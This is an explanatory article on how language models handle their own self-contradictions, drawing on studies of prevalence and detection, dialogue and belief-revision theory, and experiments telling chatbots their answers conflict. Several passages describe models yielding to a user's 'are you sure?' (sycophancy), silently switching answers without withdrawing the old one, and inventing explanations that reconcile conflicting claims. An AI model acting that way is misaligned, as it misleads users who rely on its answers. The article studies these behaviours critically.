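# What language models do after noticing they have contradicted themselves

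## What counts as a self-contradiction and what a model can do about it

A large language model sometimes contradicts itself in a conversation by giving two answers that cannot both be true. When the conflict comes up, the model may keep one of the answers, work the question out again, admit that it does not know, or give an explanation in which both were right. Its response matters because the user will often act on the final answer.

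### How a chat model meets its own earlier answers

A chat model has a transcript of what it said earlier, where a person would usually remember saying it. OpenAI's developer guide to conversation state describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, the developer's software resends the earlier messages, including the model's replies, followed by the new message. OpenAI also offers services that keep the history automatically, but the old text still passes through the model as input. The model therefore receives its own earlier answers the same way it receives the user's messages, as text labeled with who wrote it.

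The transcript can be missing earlier turns. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* mentions that chat interfaces can handle this limit on a "first in, first out" basis, dropping the oldest turns. A model cannot notice a conflict with an answer that is no longer in its input.

The model's earlier reasoning is often missing too. Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, and the user sees a summary of it or nothing at all. Whether the model still has that reasoning on the next turn depends on the product. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, by default models released before GPT-5.6 receive the earlier messages and replies without the reasoning behind them, while GPT-5.6 models receive whatever earlier reasoning is available. According to Anthropic's guide, *Thinking*, Opus models from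 4.5 onwards, Sonnet models from 4.6 onwards, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns, while older models keep only that of the turn in progress. Google's service returns the reasoning in encrypted form, and its guide, *Thought signatures*, recommends that developers send it back with ordinary text replies, though the service accepts a conversation without it.

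Changing models can remove the reasoning even when a product keeps it. A conversation that moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 loses the reasoning from the Fable turns. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* warns developers that a router, or a fallback after a refusal, can make such a switch even when their code doesn't request it.

A model that has only the visible transcript can see that it wrote "1932", but not whether the date came from a calculation, a source or a guess. Whether it keeps or discards the old answer, it is making an assumption about the quality of the work behind it. The same experiment on self-contradiction can therefore put a model in quite different positions, depending on when it is run and with what settings.

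A model's earlier answers also affect its later ones when nobody asks about them. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) limited how much four models could see of their own past replies in real multi-turn conversations. Replacing all those replies with one-sentence summaries, or keeping only the latest exchange, often left the quality of the answers about the same, with roughly an eighth of the text. In some conversations the full history made answers worse because mistakes in an early reply carried over into later ones, which the researchers call context pollution. A model that repeats an early mistake throughout a conversation doesn't contradict itself, so the absence of contradictions is weak evidence that the answers are true.

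### The definition and its neighbours

A self-contradiction here means two statements by the same model in one conversation that cannot both be true. Sometimes exactly one must be right, as when a model answers "yes" and later "no" to the same precise question. But two conflicting dates, names or quantities can both be wrong, in which case the model cannot correct the error by choosing one of them.

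A self-contradiction may not be obvious from the wording. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations for models that grade other models, includes self-contradiction among the flaws it inserts. Its instructions require a later turn that shifts a qualifier, so that a "primary factor" becomes "one of several factors", or that implies something that conflicts with an earlier turn. They rule out plain reversals of wording. Catching such a flaw requires comparing meanings across turns.

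A model can change its answer in response to new information without contradicting itself, as long as it withdraws the old answer. Suppose the user pastes in an engineer's report and the model replies that the date it gave earlier was wrong. If the model had instead given the new date without taking back the old one, it would have contradicted itself.

Different answers in separate chats also fall outside the definition. Models usually pick their words partly at random from a set of probable ones, so the same question can get different answers. Neither transcript contains both answers, so the model has no contradiction to notice. A conflict with a document, such as a report the model was asked to summarise, doesn't count either, because one side comes from outside the model. In a self-contradiction, both sides come from the same model, so their origin gives no reason to prefer either.

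### Five possible replies

In an invented exchange, a user asks a model about a bridge, and the model replies that it opened in 1932. Several messages later, while comparing it with another bridge, the model writes that the first bridge opened in 1934. The user then asks how old the first bridge was in 1950. The model can do five things.

| Reply | What the model might write | What settles the matter |
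|---|---|---|
| Keep the latest answer | Sixteen years old, since it opened in 1934. | The date came last |
| Keep the first answer | Eighteen years old, since it opened in 1932. | The date came first |
| Go back to the evidence | The county record gives 1933, so seventeen. Both of my dates were wrong. | A source, or a fresh derivation |
| Admit ignorance | I have given two dates and have nothing that decides between them. | Nothing; the question stays open |
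| Explain the conflict away | Both dates are right: 1932 was the completion and 1934 the opening. | A story that saves both statements |

The last reply can be legitimate. Bridges sometimes open some time after they are finished, and a model with a source for both dates would be right to point this out. The reply is explaining away when the model's only reason for the distinction is that it removes the contradiction.

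There is also a reason to keep the latest answer, since it may follow more discussion of the question. Choice-supportive bias, a greater confidence in an answer merely because one gave it, can lead a model to keep its first answer. Later experiments measure this bias by hiding the answer from the model. But an answer's position in the transcript does not establish when a bridge opened, and the visible reply often does not reveal which policy produced it. A model that writes "1934" may be repeating its most recent statement, or it may have checked. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to vary which answer came last and which one is correct.

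A model that chooses between its two contradictory answers will still be wrong if both are false. In *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) checked contradictions from an early version of ChatGPT by hand and found that both statements were false in 63.1% of them. In one example, the model gave a computer scientist's birth year as 1955 and as 1960, but he was born in 1957. For 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions, the annotators could not verify or refute the conflicting information using Wikipedia or a web search. In those cases, admitting ignorance was probably the model's best reply.

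### Noticing, acknowledging and resolving

Studies of self-contradiction often do not distinguish three steps that can occur separately. Noticing means that the model's processing registers the conflict, which an observer has to infer from the model's reasoning, internal activity or reply. Acknowledging means telling the user that two statements conflict. Resolving means arriving at one of the five replies.

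A model can notice and resolve a contradiction without acknowledging it. For example, it might write in its hidden reasoning that 1932 and 1934 cannot both be right, then give the user 1934 without comment. A model might also acknowledge a contradiction that does not exist, apologising as soon as a user alleges one even though the transcript contains none. Theories of commitment (what a speaker is publicly bound to defend or withdraw) and of repair (how speakers deal with trouble in a conversation) apply mostly to acknowledgement, because the listener may already have relied on the earlier statement.

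It also matters who finds the conflict. The model may notice it unaided during another task. A user may ask the model to check its answers for consistency, or quote the two dates and ask which is right. A user may also write "are you sure?" or insist on 1934. These last two messages add social pressure without pointing to a contradiction, and a model that then changes its answer may be showing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Experiments with such messages measure whether a model yields to a challenge. They make up a large part of the literature and are much easier to run than experiments on unaided noticing, because the researcher does not have to wait for a contradiction to occur.

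### How common contradictions are and how well models detect them

The best-known figures on prevalence come from the same 2023 study. Mündler and colleagues had four models write a total of 360 encyclopedia-style descriptions of 30 people, places and other subjects. From each sentence, they extracted a fact as a triple, such as "he; was born; 1955", removed the last element, and had the same model fill the gap in a new sentence, given the same preceding text. Human annotators then decided whether the new sentence contradicted the old one. The share of sentences with at least one contradiction was 15.7% for GPT-4, 17.7% for ChatGPT, 19.0% for Llama2-70B-Chat and 22.9% for Vicuna-13B.

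These numbers come from pairs of sentences written as alternatives for the same place in the text, and in ordinary use the model would have written only one of them. The method shows how unsettled a model's answers are, and it is closer to asking the same question in two separate chats than to finding a contradiction within one. In a real conversation, the earlier sentence would be in the transcript when the model wrote the later one, which could make the two more likely to agree. The models tested are also several generations old.

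To detect contradictions, the researchers showed a model the two sentences together and asked it to explain whether they conflicted, then answer yes or no. On text by ChatGPT, GPT-4 found 82.1% of the contradictions, and 91.3% of the pairs it flagged were correct. Vicuna-13B was correct on 90.0% of the pairs it flagged but found only 25.1% of the contradictions, even though it was shown both sentences and asked about them directly.

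The study also tested a repair in which a model received the conflicting pair and an instruction to remove the conflicting information. In the case of the computer scientist, the model deleted the date of birth, leaving readers of the edited version no sign that there had been a conflict. With ChatGPT doing the editing, this method removed between 76.3% and 89.5% of the contradictions, depending on which model had written the text.

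*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025), a newer measurement, uses actual dialogue. It splits each reply into single claims and has a model check each one against a reference text and against claims established in earlier turns. In a separate analysis of contradictions, detection improved substantially when the checking model also had the dialogue context. Because that model was assigned to check claims, the test doesn't show whether a model would raise a conflict in the middle of a conversation about something else.

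Lewis and colleagues had people annotate conversations, and only 8 of 888 claims (0.9%) were marked as contradictions, even though the researchers had deliberately included conversations that a model had flagged for contradictions. That count also covers claims that contradict the reference text. The conversations came from existing test collections, some with replies from much older models such as GPT-2, so 0.9% is no better a guide to current chatbots than the 2023 figures are. How often current models contradict themselves in ordinary use remains poorly measured.

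### Drift over a long conversation

Some contradictions are due to chance, but others may arise because the conversation has changed the model's position. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested for such changes by asking a model a question, giving it a task that filled its context window, and asking the question again. In one set of tests, a second model spent ten rounds debating the first, or trying to persuade it, on moral dilemmas and on whether to comply with risky requests. In the other set, the model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or researched them on the web, and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control.

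GPT-5's stated beliefs, measured as a choice between two opposed statements, shifted by 54.7% after debate and by 72.7% when the other model used factual information to persuade it. Claude 4 Sonnet's beliefs shifted much less, by 24.9% after debate and 27.2% after persuasion with information. Reading had smaller effects, the largest being 27.2% for Grok 4, and web research shifted GPT-5's beliefs by only 1.7%. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by the lead author Jiayi Geng, adds that more capable models were often less stable and that the shifts after reading followed the politics of the text, which random variation would not explain.

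Some of these shifts could be reasonable, since a model should be able to change its position when given a good argument. To test whether relevant information caused the shifts, Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question and had Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 read what was left. The shifts did not consistently shrink. The researchers concluded that the general framing of the text mattered more than any particular facts in it, though they acknowledged that similarity of meaning is a rough guide to which sentences carry the relevant information.

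Geng and colleagues measured the change between two answers but did not ask the models to explain it. Their formal baseline is an answer given with no context, so the study is evidence about how contradictions can arise in long conversations, but leaves open how a model would handle one. It also shows that a contradiction may be hard to find by comparing statements alone. The models were also given tasks in which the choice of a tool or an action implied a view. Under persuasion, stated views shifted within the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. After debate, the shift was 40.0% in Claude 4 Sonnet's actions and 24.9% in its stated views.

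## What theories of dialogue and belief say a speaker should do

Philosophers, linguists and logicians have long studied what people do, and should do, when their statements conflict. Theories of dialogue deal with a speaker's obligations to the listener, and theories of belief deal with which statement to give up. Both describe people or idealised reasoners, so they provide standards for judging a model's behaviour but aren't evidence of how models behave. They also mostly assume that somebody has already found the conflict, so they apply more to acknowledging and resolving a contradiction than to noticing one.

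### Commitment stores

The Australian logician Charles Hamblin introduced the commitment store, a running list of the statements a speaker has to stand by, in his book *Fallacies* (1970). He used it to model a medieval debating exercise in which an opponent put forward propositions and a respondent had to accept or deny each one. *What Hamblin's Formal Dialectic Tells About the Medieval Logical Disputation* (Pavlova, 2017) describes the respondent's store as everything the respondent has accepted, plus the negation of everything the respondent has denied. Each answer adds an entry and none are removed, so an answer that contradicts an earlier one is a wrong move.

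People in an ordinary argument need a way to take statements back. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) reviews the systems that logicians and computer scientists developed after Hamblin and lists the rules they generally share. Claiming or conceding a statement adds it to the speaker's commitment store, and retracting it removes it. Giving an argument adds at least its premises. A challenge ("why?") leaves the challenger's store unchanged but calls on the other speaker to give reasons or retract. Prakken calls this an obligation only in a loose sense, because some systems let a speaker postpone the reply or ignore an irrelevant challenge.

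The systems differ on when a speaker must resolve a contradiction. In one of Hamblin's, a speaker committed to both a statement and its negation must withdraw one of them when the other party makes a move called "Resolve". Jim Mackenzie's 1979 system extends this rule to commitments that can be shown to conflict in a short logical step. A system that Prakken published in 2000 is stricter and requires every move to leave the speaker's commitments consistent. A model that noticed its own contradiction could stay silent under the first two systems until the user raised it, but under the third it would have to withdraw its earlier answer before giving one that contradicted it.

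### When a speaker may take a statement back

Retraction is a main theme of Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe's book *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). Krabbe's *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (1999) explains why retraction is difficult. A listener who has built an argument on a premise the speaker accepted has good reason to complain if the speaker then withdraws it. But someone who never retracts anything, even when faced with strong arguments, is unreasonable to argue with. A dispute can only be resolved if one side gives up its claim or the other gives up its doubt.

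Walton and Krabbe's solution is to vary the rules with the kind of dialogue. In a permissive dialogue, the participants explore what each of them really thinks, so they have room to change their minds. In a rigorous dialogue, they argue about one issue from what they have explicitly said, and the only retraction allowed is the one that ends the dialogue. If a speaker in a permissive dialogue refuses to accept something that seems to follow from their position, the other party can demand a rigorous dialogue on that point. A speaker who loses the rigorous dialogue must accept the point, and can take it back later only by also giving up one of the premises that led to it.

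The rules also depend on the kind of commitment. Speakers must defend an assertion if challenged, but they have no duty to defend a mere concession, which is a statement they only let the other side use. A model's answer to a factual question is an assertion in this sense. Speakers may withdraw assertions, but a speaker who withdraws the claim that started the dispute loses the dispute. A speaker who withdraws a reason must also withdraw the other reasons that worked together with it in the same argument, as well as any reasons given in its support. Krabbe calls this internal stability adjustment. These consequences are deliberate, because statements would be of little use to a listener if speakers could withdraw them freely.

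Krabbe finds it plausible, however, that a speaker who withdraws an assertion need not justify the withdrawal, at least within the same dialogue. In one of his examples, Peter says that the fine skating weather is holding, Olga asks why, and Peter replies that maybe it isn't. Krabbe counts this as a successful discussion because the dispute is over. By the same standard, a model that abandons a correct answer at the first "are you sure?" breaks no rule, since the rules keep a discussion orderly but don't require the final answer to be true.

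### A contradiction run through the rules

Suppose the model from the earlier bridge example is comparing that bridge with a second one, the mill bridge. The table tracks the model's commitments under the shared rules that Prakken lists, Mackenzie's demand for resolution, and Krabbe's account of which other commitments a speaker loses by withdrawing one.

| Move | The model's commitments afterwards |
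|---|---|
| The model claims that the bridge opened in 1932 | Bridge 1932 |
| The user says that the mill bridge opened in 1933, and the model concedes it | Bridge 1932; mill bridge 1933 |
| The model claims that the bridge is the newer of the two, since it opened in 1934 | Bridge 1932; mill bridge 1933; bridge 1934; bridge is newer |
| The user points out the two dates and demands a resolution | Unchanged, but the model must withdraw a date |
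| The model withdraws 1934 | Bridge 1932; mill bridge 1933; bridge is newer |
| The user asks why the bridge is newer | Unchanged, but the model must give a reason or retract |
| The model withdraws the comparison | Bridge 1932; mill bridge 1933 |

Withdrawing 1934 removes the reason for saying the bridge is newer, but that claim stays in the commitment store, since a speaker can lose the reason for a claim and still be committed to it. A model that writes only "sorry, it was 1932" replaces one contradiction with another, because it is now committed to the claims that the bridge opened in 1932 and that it is newer than one that opened in 1933.

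Withdrawing 1932 would have satisfied the demand equally well and required no other retractions, since nothing else in the exchange depended on that date. The rules therefore make it easier to keep the answer that more of the speaker's other statements depend on. That dependence is a reason to hesitate before retracting an answer, but it isn't evidence of when the bridge opened.

### The conversational score

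A commitment store lists the commitments of one speaker. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) described a record that all the participants in a conversation share. He compared it to the score of a baseball game, which in his sense includes the runs, inning, strikes, balls and outs, and determines which moves are correct at any moment. The score of a conversation includes what the participants are taking for granted, and it determines which remarks are acceptable.

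Unlike a baseball score, a conversational score tends to adjust so that what someone has just said becomes acceptable. Lewis called this accommodation. A batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, because the rules require four. But if a remark takes for granted something that was not yet part of the conversational score, that assumption becomes part of the score, provided that nobody objects.

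A model that mentions "the crowds at the 1934 opening" could introduce a new date this way without asserting it. Lewis left the limits of accommodation open, and his rule deals with a missing assumption, so it doesn't settle what happens when 1932 is already in the score. But it shows how a model's latest answer can replace an earlier one just because the user doesn't object, even though the user may not have noticed the change.

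According to *Scorekeeping* (2018), an assertion proposes adding information to the common ground, which is what the participants jointly accept, and commits the speaker to that information. Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues (2024), in *Nevermind*, treat a retraction as a proposal to return the common ground to an earlier state, which the listeners can reject. A model that switches from 1932 to 1934 without saying so has made no such proposal, and the user may keep relying on the old date. Kukla, in *The Ethics of Retraction*, argues that people who make mistakes need retraction to repair their relationships.

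### How people repair mistakes in conversation

*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) is the classic account of repair, based on recordings of natural conversations. Repair is broader than correction because it covers trouble in speaking, hearing and understanding, and so includes things such as searching for a forgotten name. People also leave some obvious errors unrepaired.

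The study separates who starts a repair from who completes it. Speakers can start one in the turn that contains the trouble, just after that turn, or in their next turn once the listener has replied. Listeners nearly always start one in the turn right after the trouble, often after a short pause that gives the speaker another chance. Even then, they usually point to the problem and leave the speaker to fix it. In one recording, a speaker says it's about three o'clock. The listener asks what time it is, the speaker answers "Three, isn't it?", and the listener says they thought it was earlier. The speaker replies, "Oh, two. Sorry."

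The paper calls this a preference for self-correction. "Preference" here describes how conversation is organised, with the speaker getting the first chances to repair, not anyone's motives. When listeners do correct a speaker, they often soften the correction into a question, such as "You mean narrow?" Adults talking to children appear to be an exception, which the paper suggests may extend to anyone who is still learning.

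The pattern makes a user's "are you sure?" ambiguous. In human conversation, a listener who questions a statement has often already spotted a mistake, so the speaker has some reason to take the question as a hint. But the speaker can also respond by confirming the statement, and a user who asks a chatbot whether it is sure may know nothing about the subject. Schegloff and colleagues also found that people start nearly all repairs within three turns, counting the turn that contains the problem. This makes the pattern harder to apply to a model, whose two answers may be dozens of messages apart. The findings describe what people do, which is not necessarily what a model should do, but experiments with disputed answers can test whether models follow a similar pattern.

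### Belief revision and what logic leaves open

Rules of dialogue can require a speaker to withdraw something without settling what. The theory of belief revision addresses that choice. Its dominant version is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the theory represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, and defines three operations on it:

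- Expansion, K + p, adds a sentence p and everything that follows from it.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that p no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever conflicts with it. It amounts to contracting by "not p" and then expanding by p, so K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

To contract K by p, a person starts with the largest subsets of K that do not imply p. A selection function picks the best of these, and the person keeps only the sentences that all the selected subsets share. Many selection functions meet the theory's conditions on the result, so two people can start with the same beliefs, learn the same thing, follow the theory and still disagree.

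In the AGM theory of belief revision, a belief set includes all its logical consequences. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent belief set would contain every sentence in the language, and nothing in it would show which beliefs had conflicted. To avoid this, logicians work with a belief base, a list of sentences without their consequences, and restore consistency by removing some of the listed sentences, a procedure called consolidation.

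Suppose a base contains three sentences: the bridge opened in 1932, the bridge opened in 1934, and the bridge has only one opening year. Any two of these are consistent, but all three are not, so there are three largest consistent subsets. Two of them pair the single opening year with one of the dates, and selecting one of these keeps either the first answer (1932) or the latest (1934). The remaining subset contains both dates, and selecting it explains the conflict away by giving up the third sentence. If the selection function ranks the first two subsets equally and picks both, they share only the sentence that the bridge has one opening year, so the speaker admits to not knowing which year it was.

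Logic permits all four. The list leaves out going back to the evidence because that would add something that was not in the base. Gärdenfors proposed narrowing the choice with a ranking called epistemic entrenchment, in which people first give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value. This ranking favours keeping a general assumption about bridges over keeping a single date, but it gives no reason to prefer one date over the other.

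### Why the newest statement should not always win

One of AGM's conditions does favour recent information. The Success postulate requires that p always belong to K * p, so if p conflicts with older sentences, some of those must be removed. This suits new evidence, such as a report that the user pastes in, because the model didn't have it when it gave its first answer.

The postulate is controversial even for new evidence, since a person may reasonably find some claims too implausible to accept. Logicians have developed alternatives that drop it. In semi-revision, a person accepts a sentence that contradicts existing beliefs only if it has more epistemic value than those beliefs. In selective revision, a person can accept part of the new information and reject the rest.

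A speaker's own latest guess has a weaker claim to priority. AGM treats p as an input that changes the belief set, whereas a model's second date is an output, produced from its training and the conversation. If the model treated that output as new evidence under the Success postulate, the second date would replace the first merely because it came later, and a third guess would replace the second for the same reason. A second answer can still be informative if the model worked it out afresh, but its weight then depends on how good that work was.

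Sometimes the latest answer is right because the world has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes revision, in which someone learns more about a fixed situation, from updating, in which the situation changes. Unlike a bridge's opening date, the number of tickets left can change. A model that reports four left and then, after checking again, reports three has not contradicted itself, because the two numbers refer to different times.

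### The odds after two conflicting answers

Belief revision aims at consistency, so it doesn't measure how likely the surviving answer is to be true, but a simple probability calculation can. Suppose that a question has a yes-or-no answer, that yes and no are equally likely at the outset, and that a process for answering it is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true. Suppose also that errors are independent, so a mistake in one answer doesn't change the chance of a mistake in the other.

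If the process runs twice, the probability that the first answer is right and the second wrong is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The reverse has the same probability. If the answers conflict, one of these two things must have happened, so the second answer is as likely to be right as the first.

Now suppose that the second answer comes from a better process, such as a careful calculation, which is right 90% of the time. The probability that only the second answer is right is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability that only the first is right is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. When the answers conflict, the second is right with probability 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79. If the better process had produced the first answer instead, the first would have the same advantage.

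With four possible answers, both of the model's answers can be wrong. Suppose again that each process is right 70% of the time, and that it picks each of the three wrong options 10% of the time. When the two answers differ, each has a relative weight of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 of being right, and each of the two options the model didn't mention has a weight of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The weights add up to 0.16, so each answer has a 0.4375 probability of being right, and there is a 0.125 probability that neither is.

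| Situation | First answer right | Second answer right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, both processes 70% accurate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Yes or no, 70% and then 90% accurate | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Four options, both 70% accurate | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.125 |
| Four options, both 70% accurate, with a shared fault in a fifth of cases | 0.276 | 0.276 | 0.447 |

The last row does not assume that errors are independent. Independence is a strong assumption for two answers from the same model, because both depend on the same training and the model usually has the first answer in its input when it writes the second. Here the model misreads the question in a fifth of cases and then picks both answers at random from the wrong options. In the remaining cases its errors are independent and it is right 87.5% of the time, which keeps its overall accuracy at 70%. The chance that neither answer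 is right more than triples.

A shared source of error also makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. If two yes-or-no answers are each right with probability 0.70 and their errors are independent, they are right with probability 0.84 when they agree. If the second answer merely repeats the first, that probability stays at 0.70. When two equally accurate processes give conflicting answers to a yes-or-no question, each answer is still equally likely to be right, however closely their errors are linked.

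In real contradictions, both answers can be wrong far more often than in these examples. If errors are independent and there are very many possible answers, a model with accuracy a has a chance of about (1 − a) / (1 + a) that both conflicting answers are wrong, which is about 18% at 70% accuracy. Mündler and colleagues found a rate of 63.1% for ChatGPT, which would imply an accuracy of only about 23%. One likely reason is that models contradict themselves mostly on questions where their accuracy is low, in which case a model's average accuracy would be a poor guide to whether either conflicting answer is right.

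### When each reply is justified

Keeping the latest answer is justified when it came from a more reliable process or from new evidence. Keeping the first is justified on the same grounds, for instance when the model took a date from a document and later mentioned a different one in passing. Either choice requires some information about how the model reached each answer, which the transcript may not show.

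Going back to the evidence is the best reply when the model can consult a source or work the question out in a way that doesn't repeat the earlier errors. In the yes-or-no case with even odds, the first two answers cancel out, so a third independent answer is right with probability 0.7, the model's accuracy on a single answer. In the four-option case, a third answer that matches one of the first two raises the probability that the matching answer is right from 0.4375 to about 0.84. If the model has misread the question, though, a third attempt with the same reading adds little, and the model would do better to reread the question or ask the user what they meant.

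Admitting ignorance is justified when no such check is available and a wrong answer would be harmful enough. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong answer is worth −c, and an admission of ignorance is worth 0. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth giving only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). When p is 0.4375, guessing is worthwhile only if c is less than about 0.78, so the model should abstain even when an error does slightly less harm than a right answer does good. When p is 0.79, guessing is worthwhile until an error does nearly four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

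Explaining the conflict away means giving up the assumption that makes the statements incompatible, so it is justified only if there is a separate reason to doubt that assumption.

The theories of dialogue also require a model that has changed its answer to say so and to withdraw or rework the conclusions it drew from the old one. This applies whichever answer the model keeps.

### Whether a model can have commitments

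A critic could object that none of this applies to a language model. Commitment to a statement seems to require a speaker who can give their word and face consequences for breaking it. A model has no reputation to protect within the conversation, and it may have no beliefs. On this view, a model that writes 1932 and then 1934 has produced two pieces of text without going back on a commitment.

In the literature on dialogue, commitments are public. Prakken defines them as publicly declared points of view, which may or may not match what the speaker believes. In his example, a defendant who maintains his innocence in court while knowing that he is guilty is still committed to his innocence, and the prosecutor can hold him to what he has said. In Prakken's framework, a speaker's commitments after a move depend only on that move and the commitments before it, so anyone with a transcript and the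 rules can work them out without knowing anything about the speaker's mind. Belief revision can be read in a similar way. The philosopher Isaac Levi took a belief set to contain what a person is committed to believing, which is usually more than the person actually believes.

The reply does not show that every part of the theory applies to models. Walton and Krabbe also recognise "dark-side" commitments, deeper convictions that a speaker may be unaware of until the discussion brings them out, and the critic's doubts include whether a model has anything like these. Retraction also has different consequences for a model. A person who keeps changing their story loses arguments and credibility, which gives them a motive to be careful. When a model reverses itself, much of the harm falls on the user who acted on the first answer.

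A public commitment also remains after the model loses access to the record of it, so the user can still fairly hold the model to 1932 after the software has dropped the turn in which the model gave that date.

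## Experiments that show a model its own inconsistency

There is little direct evidence on how models resolve their own contradictions. The clearest test would be to show a model two of its own conflicting answers and record which one it keeps, if either. In one small study that comes close, researchers told chatbots that their answers conflicted. Most of the other evidence comes from contradictions that people or other models wrote, or that researchers planted in documents.

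### Telling chatbots that their answers conflict

Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, asked four chatbots whether the people in short stories knew how to do something. They chose this subject because English and Japanese speakers judge some of the stories differently. In one story, a person who has never skied studies textbooks and videos about skiing. In an earlier survey, 68% of Japanese speakers said this person knows how to ski, compared with 19% of English speakers. In another story, a person becomes able to sing well by artificial means, without training. 79% of English speakers said this person knows how to do this, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers. The researchers think the English and Japanese phrases for "know how" express different concepts.

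Between June and September 2024, the researchers put the questions to ChatGPT-4o, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini, asking for only "yes" or "no". They asked each question in five new chats, and in five more if the answers varied. When asked in English whether someone knew how to solve a puzzle, Claude answered "yes" in four out of ten chats. Copilot always gave the same answer when a question was repeated in the same language, but it answered "no" to a question about skiing in all five English chats and "yes" in all five Japanese ones.

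If a chatbot had answered "yes", the researchers then told it that it had answered "no" in other chats, and added, "What is your real answer? Please think again." They did this for three levels of inconsistency.

| Level | Conflict that the researchers pointed out | How the chatbots responded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different answers to the same question | None stood firm. ChatGPT and Claude corrected themselves differently in different chats. |
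| 2 | Different answers to two questions of the same type | ChatGPT and Claude again made varying corrections. Gemini sometimes stood firm and tried to show that the two cases differed. |
| 3 | Different answers to the same question in English and Japanese | Copilot conceded, but its corrections varied. Gemini stood firm three times, always in Japanese. |

Mizumoto and colleagues use the term "meta-inconsistency" for cases where a chatbot agrees that its answers conflict and corrects itself, but its corrections conflict with each other, so the contradiction remains. They concluded that the chatbots they tested had no fixed policy for such cases.

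A chatbot could produce the same pattern by simply yielding to the user. If it drops whichever answer the user questions, it will switch from "yes" to "no" in some chats and from "no" to "yes" in others. Its corrections will then conflict even though it never weighed one answer against the other. Asking it to "think again" also encourages it to change its answer. A control in which the user reports a conflict that never happened would help to distinguish yielding from resolving a contradiction.

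The chatbots also couldn't see the chats containing the other answers, so they had only the user's claim that the answers conflicted. The study is therefore evidence about acknowledging and resolving an alleged conflict, but not about noticing one.

At the third level, conceding may have been a mistake. If the English and Japanese phrases mean different things, "no" in English and "yes" in Japanese can both be right. Copilot's answers about skiing and singing matched the majority view in each language, yet it agreed that they were inconsistent. Gemini's refusals were more defensible, although the researchers found that its reasons were inconsistent or missed the point.

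### Explaining the conflict away

Gemini defended both of its answers by arguing that two similar cases differed. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) tested how well models can reconcile conflicting statements when told to. It gave 13 models pairs of short statements that seemed to conflict, such as "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday", and asked for a plausible explanation that would make both true, for example that Cassie's job is to buy coffee for her colleagues.

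A separate judge model scored each explanation. If P is the first statement, H the second and E the explanation, E succeeds when it meets two conditions:

- P and E together entail H, meaning that someone who read them would conclude that H is most likely true.
- E does not contradict P.

On 195 pairs, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 62.6% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 62.1% when it didn't. The smallest Qwen3.5 model did worst, succeeding 11.3% of the time without reasoning. The first condition was harder for models to meet. Their explanations usually fitted the first statement but often failed to make the second one likely.

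Turning on reasoning raised the success rate of all 13 models. But among explanations written with reasoning, doubling the output length was associated with 44% lower odds of success, after adjusting for the model and the share of human annotators who had called the pair contradictory. That share measures difficulty only roughly, so longer reasoning may partly reflect harder pairs.

The success rates are also approximate, because the judge agreed only moderately with two human annotators. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.37 with one annotator and 0.39 with the other. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.43.

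These conditions don't require the explanation to be true, so a model could meet them by inventing a reason for the two dates in the earlier bridge example. Chan and colleagues describe their task as a first stage, and a later stage checks the proposed explanations against evidence. A model that stops after the first stage has explained the conflict without checking whether its explanation is true.

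The pairs came from a collection in which, on average, only 62 of 100 annotators had called the statements contradictory. Many of the pairs could therefore be explained in a way that made both statements true. The instructions also asked the models to reconcile statements they had not made themselves, so the results show how well models can reconcile statements, but not how often they would choose to do so after contradicting themselves.

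The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, by rewarding it for successful explanations. Its accuracy on a set of murder mysteries rose from 38.4% to between 40.5% and 43.5%, depending on the training settings. Practice at reconciling statements may improve reasoning more generally. But the reward didn't depend on whether an explanation was true, so it is unclear whether this training would make a model quicker to explain away its own errors.

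### Two datasets from 2024

Earlier work treated recovery from a contradiction as a skill that models could learn from examples. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024) had six annotators extend 27,180 Chinese conversations for *Inconsistent dialogue responses and how to recover from them*. For each conversation, the annotators wrote a next line that contradicted something the same speaker had said, an explanation of the contradiction, and the other speaker's reply. In an example from their guidelines, a speaker says they went to the supermarket yesterday and later says they have stayed at home for four days.

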